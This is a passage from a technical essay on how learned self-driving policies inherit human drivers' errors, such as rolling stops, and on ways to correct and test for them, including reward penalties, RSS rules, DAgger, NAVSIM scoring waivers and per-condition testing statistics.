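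Lu and colleagues then examined a sample of 80 failures. In three of them, the car ran a red light and collided, once under the combined policy and twice under the imitation method. They note that their reward did not cover traffic rules, so the combined policy had learned these only by imitation. Running a red light without a collision would not have counted as a failure.

### When the reward has no term for the error

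At an empty four-way stop, a car in its lane is well over a metre from other vehicles and from the road's edge. Both of Waymo's penalties are then zero, whether the car rolls or stops. Suppose that the policy rolls with probability $p$, and that the developer adds a penalty $c$ for each roll. If nothing else at the junction affects the reward, training maximises

$$-c\,p+\lambda\left[0.7\ln p+0.3\ln(1-p)\right],\quad\text{which gives}\quad\frac{c}{\lambda}=\frac{0.7}{p}-\frac{0.3}{1-p}.$$

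Without a penalty, the solution is $p=0.7$ for every positive $\lambda$, so the policy rolls exactly as often as people do, no matter how much weight the developer gives to the reward.

The penalty needed to change this depends on how the developer ties the policy to human behaviour. Wang and colleagues' robot system multiplies the original policy's probability for each action by $\exp(Q/\lambda)$, where $Q$ is the total reward expected after that action, then rescales the results. The table compares the two forms.

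| Share of passes in which the policy rolls | Penalty with Waymo's form | Penalty with Wang and colleagues' form |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.8λ | 0.8λ |
| 10% | 6.7λ | 3.0λ |
| 1% | 70λ | 5.4λ |

A modest penalty is enough if the car always takes the most likely action, because stopping only has to become more likely than rolling. If the car samples its actions, Waymo's form requires a much larger penalty, since the logarithm counts heavily against a policy that gives a common recorded action a very low probability.

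A reward for speed makes the error more common. If the reward for the time saved by rolling is $\lambda$, the policy rolls in 84 per cent of passes instead of 70. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress made their car cover more of its route without much loss of safety, but at a stop sign the same reward would favour rolling.

Developers can also learn the reward from demonstrations, but the learned reward may then contain the demonstrators' error. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) trained a policy to imitate the demonstrators, added increasing amounts of random noise to its actions, and fitted a reward that ranked the less noisy runs higher. Policies trained on this reward could significantly outperform the demonstrators in simulated robot tasks and Atari games.

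The clone would roll through the empty stop in 70 per cent of passes. Replacing half of its decisions with coin flips would lower that to 60 per cent, and replacing all of them would lower it to 50. Rolling becomes rarer as the noise increases, so the fitted reward would probably score rolling as good driving. Brown and colleagues assume that the demonstrations are better than random behaviour. This holds for driving as a whole but not at this junction, where a coin flip produces more full stops than the drivers do.

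### Thirty minutes of human driving

If rewards can teach most of driving, a developer may need very little human data, and people can check a small dataset by hand. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested how little is enough. They used self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the road users in a simulator, so the traffic improves as the policy does. The reward was 1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise.

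Self-play alone can produce competent driving that people would find alien. With such a reward, a car might learn to reach its destination in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. To prevent this, Cornelisse and colleagues first cloned a policy from 200 nine-second clips, or 30 minutes of human driving. They then froze this policy, called the anchor, and penalised the self-play policy for differing from it:

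$$\min_{\theta}\;L_{\text{reward}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\left[D_{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{anchor}}(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta}(\cdot\mid o)\right)\right]$$

$L_{\text{reward}}$ is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far the two policies' action probabilities differ given the observation $o$. This objective compares the policies in situations that the new policy reaches by itself, which Waymo's objective does not.

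Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card and covered about 63 years of simulated driving. Cornelisse and colleagues tested the policies in 10,000 new scenes where the other road users repeated recorded human movements. The imitation model in the table, SMART, received further training in simulation.

| Training | Human data | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% |
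| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% |
| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% |

The anchor also made collisions less severe. Without it, 23 per cent of at-fault collisions changed the car's velocity by more than 15 mph, compared with 2 per cent for an anchored policy. But the car left the road more often with the 30-minute anchor, in 1.4 per cent of scenes instead of 0.6. In the 200 scenes with the most interaction between road users, the best anchored policies still caused collisions in 2.1 to 2.8 per cent of runs. These results all come from simulations in which recorded traffic could not react to the car, so they are weaker evidence about how people would respond to it.

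When the anchor controlled one car among recorded traffic, it reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road in only 37 per cent of scenes, compared with 97 per cent for the final policy. Cornelisse and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning corrected at least some of the anchor's errors, though they do not know exactly how. The reward gives the policy an incentive to avoid collisions but not rolling stops.

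A reviewer could watch all 200 clips in under an hour and replace any that broke the written standard. But if empty four-way stops made up 0.5 per cent of the clips, only one clip would show one. The anchor would contain almost no information about that condition, so the outcome would depend mostly on the reward, which slightly favours rolling through the stop. With a discount of 0.99 for every tenth of a second, a two-second halt reduces the value of reaching the destination by 18 per cent. The self-play policies showed this preference for speed, finishing in 38 steps on average without the anchor and 64 with it.

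The policy's inputs would also have to change, because they cover nearby road users, lanes and road edges but not signs or traffic lights. A team could add the signs, include a few hundred checked stops in the anchor's data and penalise rolling stops. This would still require far less human driving than ordinary imitation does.

### Fixed rules around a learned policy

A developer can also leave the policy unchanged and block certain actions. The best-known proposal for this is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, which argues against relying on pure imitation. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) bases RSS on five rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on the right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid any accident you can without causing another.

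The first rule becomes a minimum gap to the car ahead:

$$d_{\min}=\max\left\{0,\;v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes at $b_{\max}$ while the rear car accelerates at $a_{\text{acc}}$ until it responds, and then brakes at only $b_{\min}$.

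Suppose that both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car accelerates at up to 2 m/s² and then brakes at 4 m/s², and the front car can brake at 8 m/s². Then

$$d_{\min}=10+0.25+55.1-25=40.4\text{ metres}.$$

If the gap falls below this, the rear car has half a second to respond and must then brake at 4 m/s² or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The required gap depends heavily on the assumptions, and would be 65 metres if the front car could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the assumed values, since very cautious ones would prevent a normal flow of traffic.

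*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof that cars following the rule for distance in the direction of travel do not collide, under the model's assumptions. The full model also includes sideways distance. According to *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026), two vehicles are in a dangerous situation only if they are too close both in the direction of travel and sideways.

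RSS can therefore correct some errors that drivers share. If most customers follow one second behind the car ahead on a particular motorway, a policy may learn to keep a gap of 20 metres, and RSS would make the car brake until the gap was 40 metres. But how strict RSS is depends on its parameters. The three-second standard that Bogdoll and colleagues applied to Waymo's recordings would require 60 metres, so a car 45 metres behind would satisfy RSS but break that standard.

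At the empty four-way stop, no other car is within the safe distance, so RSS lets the car roll through. If a hedge hid the cross street, RSS might slow the car, but only because of the limited visibility. RSS also permits speeding on an empty road and crossing a solid line with nobody nearby. Shashua wrote in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* (2017) that RSS lets a car break traffic law to escape a collision, as long as doing so does not cause another.

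These limits reflect the intended scope of RSS rather than mistakes in it. Mobileye's *RSS Explained* (2019) separates explicit rules, such as speed limits and stop signs, from implicit ones, such as keeping a safe distance, and RSS formalises the implicit ones. Slides published by NIST, the US standards agency, make the same distinction. Mobileye describes the explicit rules as easy for an autonomous vehicle. That is plausible if engineers code the stop directly, but Tesla's 191 failed tests at stop signs suggest that stopping correctly is harder for a learned policy.

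A developer can add an explicit stop-sign rule as another limit on the policy's actions. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* describes a 2026 system of such limits, in which five rules each use the scene to compute a bound on steering, throttle or braking. The collision rule checks only for obstacles in a zone around the policy's planned path, because a fixed zone in front of the car made it brake needlessly for parked cars. When the policy is already steering around an obstacle, the rule narrows the zone around the path so that it does not block the manoeuvre.

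Blocking an action does not remove the habit from the policy. If the policy always rolls through stop signs and the rule misses one sign in 100, the car rolls through one stop in 100. If training has also reduced the policy's rate of rolling to 1 per cent, and the two failures are independent, the car rolls through one in 10,000. The failures may not be independent if the policy and the rule rely on the same cameras, so the rule would be more useful if it could also find stop signs on a map.

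### DAgger and its expert

Instead of writing a reward or a rule, a team can ask people what the policy should have done. The standard method is Dataset Aggregation, or DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011. It starts with a policy cloned from demonstrations, then repeats four steps:

1. The policy runs, sometimes sharing control with an expert.
2. The expert supplies the correct action for the situations that the policy reached.
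3. The team adds these labels to all the earlier data.
4. The team retrains the policy on the enlarged dataset.

DAgger addresses compounding error by teaching the policy what to do after its own mistakes. Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues explain in *MIND MELD* that DAgger's error bound grows in proportion to the task's length, while the bound for behavioral cloning grows with the square of the length.

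The guarantee still measures how far the policy falls short of its expert. An expert who would roll through the empty stop labels the roll as correct, and each round adds more such labels. A policy that rolls every time can then satisfy the guarantee perfectly.

DAgger also takes a lot of work, since the expert has to label every step. In a common variant, human-gated DAgger, a supervisor watches and takes over only when something seems wrong. Fleet-DAgger, published in 2022, extended interactive learning to fleets with fewer supervisors than robots, which required a way to decide which robots to help first. If that decision depends on how uncertain each policy is, supervisors will seldom help a car whose policy has low uncertainty when it rolls through junctions.

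### Errors that supervisors share

A driver who rolls through stop signs is unlikely to take over when the car does the same. Let $q$ be the probability that a supervisor intervenes when the policy makes a particular error, and let $e$ be the share of passes in which it makes that error. Suppose that the team retrains the policy only on the latest drives, using the supervisor's action wherever there was an intervention and the policy's own action elsewhere. If the policy samples its actions, its error rate after one round is

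$$e_{\text{new}}=e\,(1-q).$$

The table compares the rolling stop with an error the supervisor does not share, such as drifting towards parked cars. The policy initially makes each error in 70 per cent of the relevant passes.

| | Not shared, $q=0.9$ | Shared, $q=0.02$ |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70% | 70% |
| After one round | 7% | 68.6% |
| After three rounds | 0.07% | 65.9% |

At this rate, halving the rolling stops would take 35 rounds. If the car always takes the most likely action, it never improves, because 98 of every 100 passes still show a roll. The supervisor has to correct more than half of the errors before the most likely action changes.

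Supervisors may also override correct behaviour. An impatient driver may press the accelerator when the car comes to a full stop at an empty junction. If this happens in a share $g$ of full stops, the formula becomes

$$e_{\text{new}}=e\,(1-q)+(1-e)\,g,$$

and the error rate settles at $g/(g+q)$. With $g=0.1$ and $q=0.02$, the policy ends up rolling in 83 per cent of passes, more often than the original drivers did.

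The model pessimistically assumes that everything the supervisor lets pass becomes an example to copy. A team could train only on the interventions, but then it would have only 20 examples of stopping from every 1,000 rolls, and they would come from the few supervisors who object to rolling. Some methods, such as Expert Intervention Learning, which Schrum and colleagues cite, use both the moments when the expert intervenes and those when the expert does not.

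### Corrections combined with rewards

Current robot systems add rewards to corrections, so they do not depend only on the supervisor. In its 2025 work on π\*0.6, Physical Intelligence had robots make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes, sometimes on their own and sometimes with an expert who could take over. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network, the value function, learned to predict how many steps remained until success, with a large penalty for failure.

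Comparing an action's result with this prediction shows whether the action helped. During training, the policy receives a label marking each action as good or bad by this measure, so it can learn from poor attempts without imitating them. Once the robot is deployed, engineers set the label to "good".

Human corrections always get the good label, whatever the value function predicts. Physical Intelligence calls this reasonable if experts always provide good corrections, but acknowledges that even experts cannot guarantee consistent quality and that taking over disrupts the task. The company relies on corrections mainly to fix large mistakes. In a car trained this way, a supervisor might take over to avoid a cyclist and then roll through the next stop sign before handing back control. Training would label both actions good.

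The reward has a similar weakness. It deducts one point for every step before the task is finished, so a rolling stop that saves two seconds would tend to score higher than a full stop. The company also showed how to target a specific error in a test where a robot folded an orange T-shirt and sometimes left the collar face down. A fold counted as a success only if the collar faced up, so the value function could learn to predict the error as a failure. Developers could treat rolling stops the same way, by counting every drive that contains one as a failure.

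In 2026, Wang and colleagues took this approach further. They let supervisors intervene during their robots' attempts and replaced the usual single estimate of an action's value with a distribution of possible results. A distribution preserves a rare success that an average can hide among many failures. This could help a policy learn from a few excellent attempts, but it would favor full stops only if they earned more reward than rolling stops.

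*BEE* (2026) examines how human corrections should guide reinforcement learning on real robots. It builds on a method that freezes a large pretrained policy and trains a second policy to adjust the first one's proposed actions while staying close to them. As with $\lambda$ in Waymo's objective, an error in the frozen policy will tend to persist unless a correction or a reward counts against it.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* uses no further expert actions, so supervisors can neither add new errors nor make corrections. It describes earlier work by Ghasemipour and colleagues that built rewards and success detectors from predictions of how many steps remain to finish a task. If such a predictor were trained on drivers who roll through stops, it would probably treat a full stop as a delay.

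### Correcting the supervisors

A team can correct supervisors' errors more easily if it knows what the supervisors should have done. Schrum and colleagues' MIND MELD, from 2022, measures each person's bias on tasks with known answers. Participants watched recorded drives in a simulator and turned a steering wheel to show how the car should have steered. A path-planning program computed the right steering angle at each moment. A neural network then learned to improve each person's steering labels, using a short list of numbers that described the person's tendencies, such as turning too far or reacting late.

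The researchers trained the network on 76 people and tested it on 42 others. The second group completed the calibration tasks, then taught a simulated car to reach a ball without hitting obstacles. MIND MELD brought their labels 37.6 per cent closer to the correct ones. Cars trained with it reached the ball 2.1 times as often as cars trained with DAgger and 2.6 times as often as those trained with behavioral cloning. The advantage over DAgger was larger for people who reacted late, which supports the explanation that the advantage came from correcting labels.

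Because the correct answers come from a program, this method can detect an error that every participant makes. If all 76 people turned late, the network could still learn to correct the delay, but comparing participants with each other would not reveal it. However, Schrum and colleagues assume that people err consistently across tasks. A driver who is careless only at empty four-way stops would look almost perfect on an obstacle course.

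Adding a few empty four-way stops to the calibration tasks would reveal the habit, but the network could not correct it reliably. It receives only the person's labels over a short period and the description of their style, with no camera image, so it cannot distinguish a roll at a stop sign from the same gentle braking at a yield sign, where no stop is necessary. The calibration results would be more useful for choosing which supervisors to trust at stop signs. MIND MELD also improves only the labels that people give, so it has nothing to correct when a supervisor lets the car roll without giving a label.

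The simplest way to raise $q$ is to show supervisors the written standard and tell them to take over whenever the car breaks it. Software can also check the drives afterwards, as it checks customers' recordings, and replace each roll that it finds with a full stop. If it finds 80 per cent of the rolls that supervisors missed, the effective value of $q$ rises from 0.02 to

$$1-0.98\times0.20=0.804.$$

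The policy's rate of rolling then falls from 70 to 14 per cent after one round and to 3 per cent after two, if the software is equally likely to miss a roll at any junction. If the software always misses rolls at the same junctions, perhaps because a hedge hides the sign from the cameras, $q$ is still 0.02 there, and the policy rolls through them in 66 per cent of passes after three rounds of corrections.

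## Testing a policy for errors copied from people

After a team filters its data or adds rewards and corrections, it has to check whether the policy now stops at empty junctions. Many standard tests can't show this, because some use recorded human driving as the correct answer and others average over so much driving that one type of junction hardly affects the result.

### Scoring similarity to human driving

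The simplest test compares the path the policy outputs for a recorded scene with the path the driver took. The usual measure is average displacement error, the mean distance between the two paths at matching times.

Suppose a two-second stop leaves a car 3.6 metres behind one that rolls through at 4 mph. In 100 recorded passes, drivers rolled through 70 times and stopped fully 30 times. A policy that always stops ends up 2.5 metres from the driver on average, while one that always rolls ends up 1.1 metres away and so gets the better score. The rolling policy's advantage grows as more drivers roll.

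Displacement error is also a poor guide to driving ability in general. *NAVSIM* (2024) notes that about 75 per cent of the scenes in nuScenes, a popular driving dataset, involve trivial straight driving. A network that received only the car's own motion, with no view of the road, achieved state-of-the-art displacement errors on that dataset. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) compared 83 planners and found almost no correlation between displacement error and the score in a closed-loop test, in which the policy's own actions determine what it faces next.

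An alternative test compares the policy with paths that people have rated. *SimWAM* (2026) describes a benchmark with three reference paths per scene, each rated by people from 0 to 10. A full stop can then score well even where the recorded driver rolled through the stop, but only if one of the three paths contains a full stop and the raters apply the written standard.

### How NAVSIM scores a plan

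NAVSIM scores the consequences of a plan instead of its similarity to the driver's. The policy receives a real scene and plans the next four seconds. A simulator then carries out the plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The first version calculates

$$\text{score}=NC\cdot DAC\cdot\frac{5\,EP+5\,TTC+2\,C}{12}.$$

$NC$ is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, or 0.5 if it hits a static object. $DAC$ is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. $EP$ measures the car's progress as a share of what PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, could safely achieve. $TTC$ is 1 if the car's time to collision never falls below a minimum, and $C$ is 1 if the ride is comfortable.

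The recorded human driver scores 94.8 out of 100 on the test scenes. Nearly all the lost points come from progress, where the human scores 87.5. The human scores 99.9 for comfort and 100 on every other component. The overall score is high partly because NAVSIM excludes scenes in which the human scored below 80, to remove faulty labels and ensure that every scene has an acceptable solution. It also excludes scenes that a car could handle by keeping its speed and heading. The test therefore mostly lacks human errors severe enough to bring the score below 80.

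By October 2026 at least one policy, DriveZero, had matched the human's total score. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) lists DriveZero, which was trained without human demonstrations, at 94.8, and DrivoR-Scale, which learned from them, at 94.6. DriveZero drives differently from the human, who caused no collisions. It has collisions in roughly 1 per cent of scenes or more, but its progress score of 93.1 compensates for them.

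These scores don't measure whether a policy obeys stop signs, because the first version checks neither stop signs nor traffic lights. An otherwise perfect roll through a stop sign with 87.5 per cent progress would score 94.8, while a full stop that reduced progress to 60 per cent would score 83.3.

### Why version 2 excuses human violations

Cao and colleagues' second version adds checks for driving direction, traffic lights and lane keeping, but still none for stop signs. It also splits comfort into two parts, $HC$ and $EC$:

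$$\text{score}=f_{NC}\,f_{DAC}\,f_{DDC}\,f_{TLC}\cdot\frac{5f_{EP}+5f_{TTC}+2f_{LK}+2f_{HC}+2f_{EC}}{16}$$

$DDC$, $TLC$ and $LK$ stand for the three new checks, in the order above. Each $f$ is the policy's own result on one check, unless the recorded driver scored 0 on that check in the same scene. In that case, $f$ is 1 whatever the policy did.

Cao and colleagues give two reasons for this waiver. The labels may be wrong, as when a map misplaces a lane boundary and the software records a violation that never happened. The driver may also have had a good reason for the violation, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to pass an obstacle. Without the waiver, a policy would lose points for handling such scenes properly. But they acknowledge that human driving is not always a gold standard for safety, and that the waiver could hide important failures.

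*When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the waiver applies. The human failed at least one check in 12,576 of 103,288 NAVSIM training scenes, or 12.2 per cent. Lane keeping accounted for 9,982 waivers, traffic lights for 2,156 and driving direction for 876. The human also failed a check in 1,816 of 12,146 test scenes, or 15 per cent.

Many of these failures probably don't reflect bad driving. A car fails the lane-keeping check if it stays more than half a metre from the centre of its route for about two seconds outside a junction, which a careful driver might do to pass a parked van. Guo and colleagues also had scores for 16,384 alternative paths in every scene. In 1,057 of the 2,156 traffic-light cases, every path failed, which suggests a faulty label or a car already past the line. Every path failed in only 151 of the lane-keeping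 cases. In the rest, at least one path would have passed, though taking it might have meant waiting behind a parked van.

The counts do not separate faulty labels and justified exceptions from real violations. Reviewers could estimate the proportion of each by watching a random sample of the waived scenes. A sample of 100 would give each proportion to within about ten percentage points.

### What the waiver hides

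Under the waiver, the recorded human driver can never score 0 on a check. *SimWAM* gives the driver 100 for both lane keeping and traffic lights on the test scenes, although Guo and colleagues found failures there. It reports a total of 90.3 for the driver, but the listed components imply about 94.4, probably because early version-2 code left the waiver out of the total. Deducting points for violations at the training-scene rates gives about 90.5. *CausalDrive* (2026) reports scores from before and after the correction in separate columns, and the two should not be compared.

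The waiver excuses an error in more scenes when more people make it. If NAVSIM added a stop-sign check that reduced the score to 0 for a roll, a policy that always rolled would lose points in only 30 per cent of scenes at the junction where 70 per cent of drivers roll through. The table is based on the assumption that a full stop again reduces progress to 60 per cent and everything else is perfect.

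| Share of drivers who roll | Policy that always rolls | Policy that always stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 87.5 |
| 70% | 67.3 | 87.5 |
| 91% | 87.4 | 87.5 |
| 99.5% | 95.6 | 87.5 |

If Tesla's estimate that only 0.5 per cent of people stop fully were right, the benchmark would rank the policy that never stops above the one that always does.

A waiver can also affect training. GTRS-Dense, a driving planner, learns to predict which of the 16,384 paths pass each check. Its label generator applies the same waiver, so when the human failed a check, it marks every path as passing that check. Guo and colleagues continued training the released planner with the original labels restored and tested it without the waiver. In test scenes where the human had failed a check, lane keeping scored 2.5 to 3.5 points higher than with training on the waived labels. The planner's successive plans became less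 consistent, and its overall score did not clearly change.

*When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme failure. In one software configuration, a numerical fault sent the simulated car kilometres off the road, whether it was following the human's path or the policy's. The waiver then excused nearly every policy failure on road boundaries, direction and lane keeping. A planner that drove straight ahead and ignored all traffic scored 79.6, above the human's 74.0. When the car's motion was calculated differently, the planner scored 13.3 and the human 88.9.

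The numerical fault caused the failure, and Wei and colleagues do not know how many published results it affected. Their audit shows, however, that the waiver excuses any failure the policy shares with the human, whether or not the exception is legitimate. They recommend reporting how often the waiver turns failures into passes. A team looking for copied errors should also publish the score without the waiver, and could replace the automatic rule with exceptions that reviewers approve.

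NAVSIM's official leaderboard for version 2 uses 450 difficult real scenes and 5,462 synthetic ones. The synthetic scenes start the car from other positions near the driver's path, to test whether it can recover from small deviations. In March 2026, PDM-Closed, which receives the exact positions of other road users, led with 56.6. DrivoR, which works from sensor data, scored 54.5. DrivoR's lane-keeping score was 94.8 in the real scenes and 56.0 in the synthetic ones. The unfamiliar starting positions probably explain much of the drop, but the synthetic scenes also have no recorded driver, so the policy's violations can't be excused for matching the driver's.

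### Why a better crash rate can hide a worse condition

Crash rates do not use human behaviour as the correct answer, but they combine many conditions. Suppose that human drivers have 4 collisions per million passes at the empty four-way stop and 2 per million at other junctions. A policy halves the rate elsewhere to 1 but triples it at the empty stop to 12. With the empty stop at 0.5 per cent of passes, the overall rates are

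$$0.995\times2+0.005\times4=2.01\quad\text{and}\quad0.995\times1+0.005\times12=1.055.$$

The fleet's collision rate falls by almost half while the empty stop becomes three times as dangerous. Discussing recalls in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman (2025) similarly notes that a vehicle with an acceptable overall crash rate can still have a specific behaviour that is unreasonably dangerous.

The mix of roads can also distort a comparison. In the North American data that Tesla submitted in Europe, with all roads pooled, cars using FSD had 61 per cent fewer minor collisions per mile than manually driven Teslas with active safety features. But 63 per cent of the FSD miles were on highways, compared with 46 per cent of the manual miles, and highways have fewer collisions per mile. On the same mix of roads as the manual cars, the cars using FSD would have had 52 per cent fewer minor collisions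 per mile.

Tesla avoids this distortion by reporting collision rates separately for highways, arterial roads, urban collectors and local access roads. But it could not adjust for traffic density, weather and road surface, time of day, or complex situations such as unprotected turns, merges in heavy traffic and construction zones.

A systematic local error usually depends on factors like these. The rolling stop, for instance, depends on whether the cross street is empty. On local access roads, Tesla reports 1.4 minor collisions per million miles with FSD and 2.8 under manual control. These figures are evidence about local roads as a whole, but they do not show how many of the 119 collisions with FSD happened at empty junctions, or whether the car had failed to stop.

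### Repeated tests on six routes

Tesla's fixed-route tests, which produced the 191 failures at stop signs, come closer to testing by condition. Tesla drove each of its six routes many times, from 32 times in Copenhagen to 184 times in Barcelona, and says it had not trained the software on any of the routes. The software passed 6,900 of 6,974 tests at roundabouts, or 98.94 per cent.

That average combines very different failure rates. Tesla's daytime results come in six unlabelled groups, which appear to correspond to the six routes. The software failed 29 of 681 roundabout tests (4.3 per cent) in one group, and 16 of 4,516 (0.35 per cent) in the other five combined. The first group also contains 113 tests of a highway entry, so the car probably drove that route about 113 times, and the route probably has about six roundabouts. If all 29 failures happened at the same roundabout, the software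 failed there on about a quarter of its visits.

Repeated runs are a good way to expose this kind of problem, because a failure that recurs at the same place is unlikely to be chance. To identify the cause, an engineer would need the results for each roundabout and the traffic on each visit. Tesla also breaks the results down by weather, but not by whether another vehicle was waiting.

Tests on the routes provide little evidence about conditions the routes do not contain. Tesla chose the routes to concentrate difficult situations and says they are not meant to be statistically representative. Thousands of tests at perhaps a few dozen roundabouts also provide less evidence about roundabouts in general than the same number of tests, each at a different roundabout. Errors that the safety driver tolerates count as passes, as they do at stop signs.

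### A test for each condition

A better procedure starts with a list of conditions to test. Some come from the written standard, such as every kind of junction where the law requires a stop. Others come from disagreements among demonstrators in the training data, as when some drivers stop and others roll through. The team should also include combinations that may matter, such as an empty junction in fog. Four features with three possible values each produce 81 combinations, so the team has to prioritize the common or dangerous ones.

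For each condition, the team then measures how often people break the standard and how often the policy does. It should use the same software for both, so a speed sensor that reads zero too early distorts both results in the same way. Whether the policy passes depends only on its own rate, but the human rate helps explain a failure.

| Drivers' error rate | Policy's error rate | Likely explanation |
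|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | The policy learned the drivers' habit |
| 2% | 40% | Training failed, the policy lacks information, or a habit spread from a similar condition |
| 70% | 0.5% | The correction worked |

Of the three policies, only the one in the last row meets the standard, but a test of similarity to human driving would penalise it most.

Engineers can find what triggers an error by changing one feature of a scene and keeping everything else the same. They might begin with a simulated empty four-way stop and then add a waiting car on the cross street. If the policy rolls through the first version and stops in the second, the empty cross street is the trigger. They could then restore the original scene and change only the lighting, or hide part of the cross street behind a hedge. To check a policy that appears to have improved, they can remove the stop sign and its road markings.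 If the car still stops, it may be relying on a map or another cue that happened to accompany stop signs in training.

Synthetic images may affect the policy too, so engineers should first test it on an unaltered synthetic copy of a real scene. Cao and colleagues did this with a policy trained only on real images. Its driving score was 62.3 on the real images and 61.0 on synthetic versions of the same views, but fell to 44.2 when the synthetic scenes placed the car elsewhere. The synthetic images themselves made little difference on average, but they could still matter in a test that depends on a small or distant sign.

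### How many passes are enough

Suppose that a team tests the policy on 10,000 randomly chosen junction passes and finds no failures. The earlier formula for collision-free driving puts the overall error rate below about 0.03 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. But only about 50 of those passes will be at empty four-way stops. For that condition, the highest error rate still compatible with the result is

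$$(1-p)^{50}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/50}\approx0.058,$$

or about 6 per cent. A policy that ran one empty stop in 20 would have a reasonable chance, about 8 per cent, of passing all 50.

The table shows how many passes without a failure the team needs for a stricter limit.

| Error rate to rule out | Passes needed in the condition | Random junction passes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 49 | about 10,000 |
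| 1% | 299 | about 60,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 600,000 |

Targeted sampling removes the factor of 200 between the last two columns. A test car that can reach 20 suitable junctions an hour makes 299 targeted passes in 15 hours. At the same pace, 60,000 random passes would take 3,000 hours. If the policy fails once, the team needs about 470 passes in the condition to rule out a 1 per cent error rate.

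Finding a widely shared error takes far fewer passes than ruling one out. A policy that rolls 70 per cent of the time has a 97 per cent chance of rolling at least once in three passes. Most of the difficulty is in putting the right condition on the list.

These calculations assume that the passes are independent, which repeated visits to the same junction are not. Suppose that the team makes 300 passes by visiting ten junctions 30 times each, and that outcomes at the same junction have a correlation of 0.3. By the earlier formula for correlated voters, each group of 30 counts as

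$$\frac{30}{1+29\times0.3}\approx3.1$$

independent passes, or 31 in total. With no failures, the limit is then about 9 per cent instead of 1. Visiting 300 different junctions once each would avoid most of this loss.

Testing many conditions also makes it more likely that an error will be missed in at least one of them. If the policy had a 1 per cent error rate in each of 100 conditions, about five would still show no failures in 299 passes each. A team that keeps retesting a policy until it gets a clean result will eventually get one by chance, so it should fix the number of passes in advance and report every attempt.

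A simulator can supply 2,995 varied passes without any road driving, enough to rule out a 0.1 per cent error rate at simulated junctions. Whether that limit applies on the road depends on how closely the policy's behaviour in the simulator matches its behaviour in the real car. The team can check this by recreating some real test passes, including failures, in the simulator. If the car rolls through a real junction but stops in the simulated copy, thousands more simulated stops at that junction are not evidence that the error has gone.

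## Tracing and repairing errors in a deployed fleet

Tests can show that a released policy rolls through empty junctions, but engineers need to know why before they can repair it. Removing rolling stops from the training data can correct a habit the policy copied from its drivers, but it will not help a car that misreads the stop sign, which may need a better camera.

### Four conditions for blaming the demonstrators

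An investigator can attribute a fleet's error to its demonstrators if four conditions hold:

1. People make the same error under the same condition, and seldom elsewhere.
2. The training data contain examples of the error.
3. The investigator has excluded other causes, such as a wrong map, a misread sign, a line of code or a reward for speed.
4. The error shrinks when engineers remove those examples and retrain the policy.

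Resemblance to human driving proves little by itself, because people make so many kinds of mistakes. Suppose an investigator starts by assuming that one fleet error in five is copied from people, and that 60 per cent of errors with other causes also happen to look like something people do. Learning that people make the error then raises the chance that the policy copied it from 20 per cent to only

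$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.8\times0.6}\approx 29\text{ per cent}.$$

The evidence that a policy learned an error from local drivers is stronger when both make the error under the same conditions. If drivers and the policy both roll through a stop when the cross street is empty, and both stop when a car is waiting there, a wrong map is an unlikely explanation, because the map is the same in both cases.

The policy's training data may also differ from how people drive on the road. Companies select their clips, and a habit common among customers could be missing from recordings by trained drivers. The investigator therefore has to count how often the error appears in the data engineers used to train the policy.

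Changing one feature of a scene at a time can reveal an error's trigger and rule out other causes. For example, if the car still rolls after engineers correct the map, the map was not the cause.

The removal experiment needs a control because two training runs on identical data can produce policies that behave differently. Each run usually starts from different random weights and processes the examples in a different order. Engineers should also retrain after removing the same number of randomly chosen clips, and repeat both versions several times.

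The size of the drop shows how much the demonstrations contributed. If a policy samples its actions and copies the drivers' 70 per cent rate of rolling stops, removing nine in ten of the rolling stops from the data lowers its rate to 19 per cent. If a reward for speed had also multiplied the odds of rolling by 2.7, the same removal would lower the rate from 86 to 39 per cent. The demonstrations would still be one cause of the error, but the policy would roll about twice as often as expected from the remaining data alone. Influence functions can help engineers choose which demonstrations to remove first.

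Anyone with a camera beside the road can check whether people make an error. Checking the other three conditions requires the training data, the car's logs and the means to retrain the policy, and outsiders rarely have any of these.

### Zoox's lane crossings

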